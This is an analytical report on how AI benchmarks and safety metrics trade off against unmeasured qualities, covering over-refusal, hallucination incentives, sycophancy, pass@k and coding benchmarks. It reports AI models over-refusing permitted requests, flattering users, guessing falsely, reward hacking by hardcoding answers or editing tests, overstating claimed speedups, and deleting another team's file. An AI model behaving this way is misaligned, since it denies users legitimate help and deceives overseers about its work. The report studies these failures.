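Information about the user can help separate harmful requests from harmless ones even when the text of the request can't. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose that flagged users send 10,000 of a million requests, including half of the 1,000 harmful ones. With a separation of 2, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 for these users alone stops 68 more harmful requests and refuses about 3,200 more harmless ones. That is about 48 more harmless requests refused for each additional harmful one stopped, compared with 2,500 when the threshold is lowered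 for everyone. But all of the additional refusals affect flagged users, who would have half of their harmless requests refused.

### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic now report on both kinds of error. OpenAI publishes a *safe completion rate*, the share of difficult conversations in which the model's response and actions comply with its safety policies. It also publishes a chart of how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored better on both axes than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, as would be expected if the frontier had shifted.

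OpenAI built the set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI points out that the results therefore don't estimate how often the model fails in normal use. Such a set also tends to favor a new model, because some of the older models' failures happened by chance and might not be repeated, and the cases weren't chosen for the new model's chance failures.

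Anthropic tests its models separately on single harmful requests and single harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A higher threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, but so could a weaker ability to recognize harmful requests. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported good results on both tests for Claude Opus 5.

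These rates describe the model, so they can miss refusals that other parts of the product cause. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has separate classifiers that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says it deliberately gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, which blocks some harmless uses. But the company measured over-refusal on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards in these areas.

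Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for the earlier Claude Fable 5 on topics covered by its usage policy, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes far more refusals in outside tests. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35%. In some of those tasks, the system flagged science questions and switched partway through to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user then gets an answer from a weaker model than the one they chose, which would not count as a failure in either error rate.

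### Harms that neither rate counts

Both rates weight every mistake equally. A model that stopped helping with insults but started helping with explosives could keep the same harmful compliance rate. The over-refusal rate likewise counts a refusal to explain how to stop a program, which is a nuisance, the same as a refusal to tell a parent which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, which could lead to an injury. Severity ratings like those of Yuan and colleagues address this problem for harmful compliance, but over-refusal needs them too.

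Averages can also hide which people the errors affect. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its average for that test set. A closely related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about mental disability, also about twice its average.

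Some harm appears only over a whole conversation. In the tests of self-harm and violence that OpenAI describes, often no single message reveals the user's intent, so scoring each request separately would miss the danger. Agents can also cause harm through their actions even when their final message is harmless, and OpenAI now tests those actions separately.

A model can also fail someone without refusing or complying. Anthropic found that Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models to some users who discussed suicide, even though its over-refusal rate was very low. The right response in such a conversation may be to keep talking, ask a question and suggest someone to call. The over-refusal rate doesn't measure how well the model does this.

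## Question-answering and preference scores against what they leave out

Developers also compare versions of a model by the share of questions each answers correctly and by how often people prefer its answers to another model's. An accuracy score gives zero to both a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know". A preference vote records which answer someone liked, possibly for its tone or length.

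### Choosing the best of many versions

In benchmark-driven development, a team makes many candidate versions of a model, which differ in their training data, reward settings or instructions. It runs every candidate on the same benchmark, keeps the one with the highest score and builds the next candidates from it. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that developers understand how to do this much better than how to create a meaningful benchmark.

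This cycle puts pressure on a model even if nobody trains it on the test questions. A developer who sees only the total score can still select by it, just as dairy breeders who selected only for milk yield also changed fertility. The breeders' formula for correlated response applies here without its heritability terms, because the next version starts as a complete copy of the winner. If the quantities are roughly normally distributed, one round of selection changes an unmeasured quantity Y by

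change in Y = i × r × σ_Y

Here i is again the selection intensity, and r is now the correlation between the score and Y across the candidates.

On average, the best of 20 candidates scores 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so i is 1.87. Suppose Y is the percentage of questions a model answers wrongly, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose also that candidates that guess more score slightly higher, so r, the correlation between score and Y, is 0.3. Each round of selection then adds 1.87 × 0.3 × 4, or 2.2 points of wrong answers. Five rounds add 11 points if every round produces as much new variation as the first. If the candidates differed mainly in how much they knew, r would be negative, because the highest scorer would usually make fewer errors, and selection would improve both quantities.

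Secret test questions prevent memorization but not this kind of selection. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, now bases 60% of its main index on questions or answers that it keeps private. On its factual test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. That is good evidence that developers hadn't trained their models to memorize the public questions. But the private questions are of the same kind, so a habit that raises the score on one set will raise it on the other.

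Teams can select test settings as well as models. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that a company may try many configurations for its new model and then compare the result with older or less favorable figures for its competitors. On AutomationBench, a test of tasks in business software, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap that large probably comes from different tools, budgets or versions of the test.

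A model's overall score can also rise while its score on another test falls. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the main index over GPT-6.1 Sol. But according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it lost 14 points on a separate test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often. This single comparison can't show whether the gain and the loss had the same cause.

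### Sixty known answers and forty guesses

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 of them and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average. If it abstains, it gets 60 right and none wrong. A developer who selects by accuracy will keep the version that guesses. Subtracting a point for each error reverses the order, because guessing then scores 36 and abstaining scores 60.

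To set the penalty for a particular use, let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). For answering to pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only above this confidence | Penalty per error | Score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains |
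|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 60 |

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that varying this threshold covers every scheme with fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

A model's confidence varies from question to question. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering adds both right answers and errors, much as adjusting a refusal threshold to reduce over-refusal increases harmful compliance. Lowering the threshold slightly below t adds (1 − t)/t errors for each extra right answer, which is one error at 50% confidence, four at 20% and 19 at 5%. Someone who counts only right answers has no reason to stop lowering it. Teaching the model more facts, or making it better at judging what it knows, allows more right answers for the same number of errors.

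### Why models keep guessing

AI researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the problem in two stages, starting with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in the text, so it has to have learned the fact itself. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

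Later training could teach the model to abstain, but accuracy scores discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, even a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh all the scores that reward guessing, so evaluators should change the main benchmarks and state the confidence target in each question.

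An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument, tested what happens when a model checks itself. The researchers asked each of four models 4,326 factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. With the check, the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply these results:

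| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

In each of the four models, the check traded accuracy for fewer wrong answers. Only about 19% to 34% of the answers it removed were right, but a developer who selected by accuracy would have rejected it every time.

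The same models also show the trade-off in the other direction. When the instructions said to always give a best guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered every question, its errors rose from 30% to 54%, or almost three new errors for each new right answer. The other three models' accuracy rose by at most one percentage point, probably because they had already answered more than 90% of the questions.

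Once the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which makes the improvement there less surprising.

### Is the scoring to blame?

The theory shows that guessing raises scores, but a model may also guess because it can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

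The SimpleQA experiment suggests that the incentive isn't the whole cause. When the instructions were equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining from every question. A model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right would have scored at least zero by following the stated rule. Training that rewarded guessing may have led the models to guess too often, but they still did so when the rule changed at test time.

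Developers also don't always choose the model with the highest accuracy. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the older model o4-mini gets 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 22% right and 26% wrong and abstains on the rest. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead.

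Another objection is that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. The right threshold also varies with the question, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can hold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges this, and that three categories leave no room for answers such as "probably 1962, but check". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that when a flawed question has a wrong answer in the key, a model that rightly abstains scores lower than one that happens to repeat the mistake.

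Rewarding honesty about confidence can create a new trade-off. Suppose a model states its confidence with each answer and loses points equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It loses 0.25 points if it is 50% sure and says so, but nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained with some rewards of this kind similarly abstained, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell. A reward designed to give no advantage to deliberate errors didn't have this effect.

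Models can also fail to learn to follow a confidence target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier training method produced the same behavior for different targets, and proposes a method that trains models to decide directly whether to answer at each target.

### The latest accuracy and error rates

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and errors separately. Its factual test covers business, law, health and other fields, and its net score subtracts a point for every wrong answer. In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The wrong answers, and Gemini's accuracy, follow from the published figures:

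| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Gemini scores higher than Claude if the scoring deducts more than about half a point per error. It left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. If it had guessed on those and got a quarter right, it would have matched Claude's accuracy. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from how often each model guesses rather than from a difference in knowledge. Running both models at several confidence targets would settle the question.

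The published *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, treats it as a measure of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with 20% accuracy and a lower rate of 40% gives 32. Artificial Analysis reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest published rate early that month, at 4%.

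The company's main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the second part is calculated as 100% minus the hallucination rate, the guesser in the 100-question example would earn 6.8 of the 15 points and the abstainer 11. At least one influential index therefore no longer rewards that kind of guessing on its factual test, though the test makes up only 15% of the index.

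### Votes between two answers

Accuracy works only for questions with a known answer. To judge open-ended conversations, Chatbot Arena, a public website founded in 2023, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from whom it beats and how often. On the usual scale, a rating difference of D points means that the stronger model wins a share of

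1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the votes.

Voters can judge tone and layout at a glance, but checking facts takes time. If headings and a friendly opening won 55% of votes between equally correct answers, they would add 35 rating points. A developer who keeps the highest-rated version will tend to keep those features, even if no one meant to select for them.

An evaluator can estimate the pull of length by adding it to the model:

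log-odds that A wins = a − b + g × (length of A − length of B)

where a and b are the strengths of the two models and g is the value of extra length. The result needs careful interpretation. Some long answers win because they contain more useful information, and removing the whole effect of length would then remove some of the quality too.

Style and accuracy don't have to conflict, since a model can learn to use headings without forgetting any facts. Accuracy then suffers at most from neglect, as with the defect reports in Wahi's study that passed more often after they were reworded in the grader's vocabulary. Length is different because a longer answer takes longer to read. If the added length contains no extra information, the answer gets a higher rating but takes more of the reader's time.

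*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. If those versions had been equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would have exceeded the true value by about 20 points on average, through luck alone. The versions surely differed, so some of the benefit of choosing the best would have been real, but publishing only the highest rating still overstates a model's quality on average.

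Some companies also received much more data from the site than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30%. To measure how much this data helps, the researchers raised its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

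Neither finding establishes a trade-off. Picking the luckiest version inflates the rating without making the model worse at anything, and training on Arena prompts may make a model more useful to people who write similar ones. Singh and colleagues interpret the gain as overfitting to the site, but a higher score on Arena-like prompts doesn't by itself show how the model's performance changed elsewhere, if at all. Singh and colleagues disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and privately tested versions of its own models for the study.

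### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after finishing the release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

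The usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

Sycophancy got worse, so it wasn't merely neglected, and the episode looks like a trade of honesty for approval. OpenAI's account can't establish how much of the increase came from the thumbs-up reward, because that would require testing the changes in different combinations. The account also doesn't show that the model was on the frontier, since a different mix of rewards might have pleased users as much with less flattery.

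Timing probably made the problem harder to see. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer within seconds, but someone who quits a job because a chatbot encouraged them to may take months to find out whether that was a mistake.

### One attempt or many

The scores so far count one answer per question. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

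1 − (1 − p)^k

Developers often improve pass@1 with reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more likely. An answer the model never produces can't earn a reward, and rare but valid approaches may disappear as probability moves toward rewarded answers.

Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. The original model solves an easy problem on 50% of attempts and a hard one on 5%. After training, it solves easy problems on 95% of attempts and hard ones never:

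| Attempts per problem | Solved by the original model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 56% | 50% |
| 16 | 78% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that on mathematics, coding and image-reasoning tests, trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one comparison, the share of problems solved within one attempt (pass@1) rose during training while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. This is good evidence of a trade-off because it follows the same model as optimization pressure increases.

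Yue and colleagues concluded more broadly that current reinforcement learning gives a model no fundamentally new ways of reasoning and mainly makes it use the ones it already had more reliably. Other researchers dispute this. They disagree partly about lucky guesses, since a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The original and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. Luck therefore explains little of the original model's success there. On the much harder AIME problems, the numbers were too small to tell the models apart. In coding, where an answer has to pass a set of tests, guessing is a much smaller problem.

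The dispute is also about how far the result extends. A trained model may look limited because its training was too short or its training problems were too similar. Yue and colleagues recommend more training at larger scale and tasks with many steps of interaction. Their main experiments used open models with up to 32 billion weights and the training methods of early 2025, so they don't set a limit on what larger systems can learn. The trade-off isn't inevitable even for small models, since training a model on solutions from a stronger one often increased the range of problems it could solve.

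The lost variety matters more when the user can check the answers. A student who asks a chatbot one question and can't check the reply is better off with the trained model in the table. A mathematician with a proof checker can run 64 attempts and keep one that works, and would solve almost twice as many problems with the original model.

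## Coding benchmarks: passing tests against the quality of the code

Developers also compare language models by how well they fix software. The best-known test, SWE-bench, uses 2,294 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that the projects' developers later fixed. A model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Evaluators then run two sets of automated tests on the patched code, as the research group Epoch AI explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other already passes on the old code and should still pass. The score is the share of problems for which the patch passes both sets.

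Many companies compete on this score. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries by September 2025 on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that human experts had checked. Companies had submitted 74 of the entries, and the best entry solved 76.8% of the problems. A company that repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring version of its system selects for whatever helps patches pass the tests.

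Optimizing a coding agent to pass tests could make its code better or worse. A coding agent is a language model that can search files, run programs and edit code. It has a limited number of tokens, and any it uses to tidy a patch can't be used to find the bug. But careful code that fits the rest of the project may also be less likely to fail a test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, passing tests and writing good code would be substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

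### What the tests leave out

Tests check how a program behaves on particular inputs. A patch can pass them all and still duplicate existing code, change files unnecessarily, slow the program down or create a security hole. An agent can also pass without working out the solution itself. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that newer versions of the projects being patched already contain the fixes, so an agent with access to them can look up the answer.

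Some tests are also too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one that required a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't read. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, even after the human check.

Replacing weak tests with stricter ones can make this second problem worse. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, had coding agents write their own tests for 619 problems and ran them on 82,579 patches. The tests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% and accepted 67%, a small loss on one measure for a large gain on the other. On only 9% of the problems did GPT-5.6 Sol's tests detect the original bug and judge every patch correctly, and no other agent did better. (The official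 tests decided which patches were right, so some of the disagreements may be mistakes in those tests.)

Measuring quality directly has its own problems. In the *SWE-Prometheus* benchmark, agents must make a project easier to test, maintain and run. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), who designed it, also tried a fixed template that added standard files to ten projects without examining them. On average, the template closed 27% of the gap between each project's rating and the maximum. In one project, the only test it added was an instruction that always passes, and a separate code checker still reported 117 errors.

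### Newer models on the same bugs

If pressure on the score were making code worse, newer models should write worse patches for the bugs that older models could already fix. Sun and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, with their matched comparison of two Claude models and another of two DeepSeek models. They used two code checkers: CodeQL, which looks for patterns associated with bugs, security holes and poor maintainability, and CodeScene, which rates how easy the code is to maintain.

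| Newer model compared with older | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 108 → 133 | 79 → 133 |
| Problems solved by both | 71 | 56 |
| Same CodeQL result | 66 of 71 | 52 of 56 |
| Same CodeScene result | 61 of 71 | 45 of 56 |
| Median difference in processor time | +0.05 seconds | −0.02 seconds |
| Median difference in peak memory | +4.5 mebibytes | +0.5 mebibytes |
| Median lines changed | 6 → 3 | 4 → 6.5 |

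The newer models solved many more problems, but the other measures hardly changed. Neither checker found a statistically significant difference in either pair. The extra memory was statistically significant in both pairs, but it was 2% for Claude and 0.2% for DeepSeek, about as much as the measurements varied from run to run. The newer Claude model wrote smaller patches than the older one, and the newer DeepSeek model wrote larger ones.

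This looks more like neglect than a trade-off. The prompt was to fix a bug and didn't mention security, speed or maintainability, and none of these counted toward the score. A small trade-off could still have gone undetected, because so few patches differed on either checker.

The comparison has other limits. It leaves out the problems that only the newer models solved, 62 for Claude and 77 for DeepSeek. All the problems came from Python projects, and 57 of the 71 that both Claude models solved came from Django. The older Claude model was a Sonnet and the newer one an Opus, a different tier. Each attempt could cost at most $0.50, which may have affected the models differently.

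The checkers are also imperfect measures of quality. About half of the human developers' fixes increased the number of CodeQL warnings, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models write better code, since human fixes may simply change more of the program.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Review by a *maintainer*, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts, is a better way to judge a patch than running tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). All but 31 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

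The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the original problem.

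METR's comparison of successive models gives little support for a trade-off. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The next model, Claude 4 Opus, passed the tests more often, but many of its additional passing patches had poor code quality, so acceptance barely rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality. Claude 4 Opus had mainly turned failures into working but untidy fixes, which might have looked like a decline in code quality to someone who examined only passing patches.

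Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't interpret the results as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. In practice, agents' patches get revised too. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 proposed changes from Claude Code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers accept most of Claude Code's changes, but nearly half only after a person has revised them. The newest model METR tested came out in 2025, so current models may do better.

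### Speedups that nobody measured

Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee quality either. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 attempts by agents to speed up open-source software. Maintainers had accepted 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The researchers then ran 30 of the accepted fixes. Of these, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, 3 helped less than the agent had claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

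In one case, an agent reported cutting a scheduling function from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test that required it to finish within 2 seconds. The function could have taken 28 times as long as reported and still passed. A maintainer suggested a limit of 1 second, another approved the change, and the project accepted it a little over an hour after the agent proposed it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. Across all the fixes, only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark, and having one didn't make acceptance more likely.

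Maintainers seem to have relied more on the agent's reputation. They accepted about 70% of an agent's fixes when it had a good record in the project, compared with 31% to 37% otherwise. This shortcut may be reasonable, but it could let an agent build a good record on changes that nobody had measured.

Fourteen of the 30 accepted fixes also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Some of these fixes may have traded correctness for speed. For example, a program runs faster if it reuses a stored result instead of recalculating it, but that result may be out of date. To establish that a fix made such a trade, someone would have to show that the old behavior was correct and that restoring it would remove some of the speedup.

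### Do agents cheat more under pressure?

An agent can raise its score more directly by writing the expected answers into the program or changing the tests. This is reward hacking, which a model can learn if training rewards passing the tests by any means. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

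Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show whether training a model harder to pass tests makes it cheat more, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-6.2 Astra is a strong model and has the lowest rate, which suggests that strong models don't need to cheat to do well. The rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer's newer model can cheat less than its older one.

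The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found smaller differences between models in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each. AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so the true rates may be higher. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, as well as on its abilities.

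Experiments that change an agent's situation give better evidence about the effects of pressure. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task under 24 conditions, which varied the difficulty, the threats in the prompt and whether the prompt prohibited cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated, even when the prompt forbade it. The frontier model of the trade-off would predict this, because an agent that can still solve the task has an honest way to improve its score, while one with an impossible task can improve it only by cheating.

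Agents also cheat more after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Labeling the cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

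So the same model can cheat much more or less depending on its situation, but neither experiment varied how strongly training had rewarded passing tests. To measure the effect of that reward, a developer would have to test one model at several points during training.

Such a test needs a reliable way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at detecting it in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a program can record when an agent takes one. Agents also often explain what they are doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that models wrote out a rationale in 72% of cases, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

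### Faster delivery and more failures

Software companies face a similar problem when they use AI to release changes faster. DORA, a Google research program, surveys software teams about *throughput* and *stability*. Throughput includes how often teams release changes and how long a change takes to reach users. DORA measures stability by the share of releases that fail and the share that are unplanned fixes (RedMonk, 2025).

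In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to TechTarget. Both fell, so the teams were not trading stability for speed. By 2025, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. The 2025 result looks like a trade-off, though both surveys compare different teams, and teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

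*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, an AI code editor, with how other projects changed over the same period. Developers added about 29% more lines of code on average, but the gain in speed was significant only in the first two months. The loss of quality lasted longer. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) puts the increase in code-checker warnings at 30% and the increase in complexity at 41%, and adds that the worse code slowed later work.

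Over time, these projects may have ended up with lower-quality code and no lasting gain in speed. However, larger programs usually have more warnings even if each line is as good as before. The share of duplicated code, which doesn't depend on program size in this way, didn't change significantly.

Gains in coding speed can also be lost before a change reaches users. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but that companies' software output rose by less. With agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and more of the changes needed revision.

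Even a small increase in the number of code changes can cause a long delay in review. If agents produce 10% more changes, a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time becomes busy 88% of the time. If reviews average 10 minutes, the average time from submission to the end of review rises from 50 minutes to 83 under the M/M/1 queueing formula. The delay grows further if the new changes also take longer to review.

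A team can shorten the review queue by reviewing less carefully or not at all. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in its 2026 data on 22,000 developers, 31% more changes went through without review and incidents per change rose by 243%. Faros sells tools for managing software teams, and these figures don't show how much of the rise in incidents came from skipping reviews.

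More recent data suggest that some of the loss may be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, October 2026) reported on more than 22 million automated builds and tests run through CircleCI, which sells this service. The success rate for the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing failures faster. Most teams still weren't delivering software any faster, partly because they had more unfinished work.

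### Evidence that would show a trade-off

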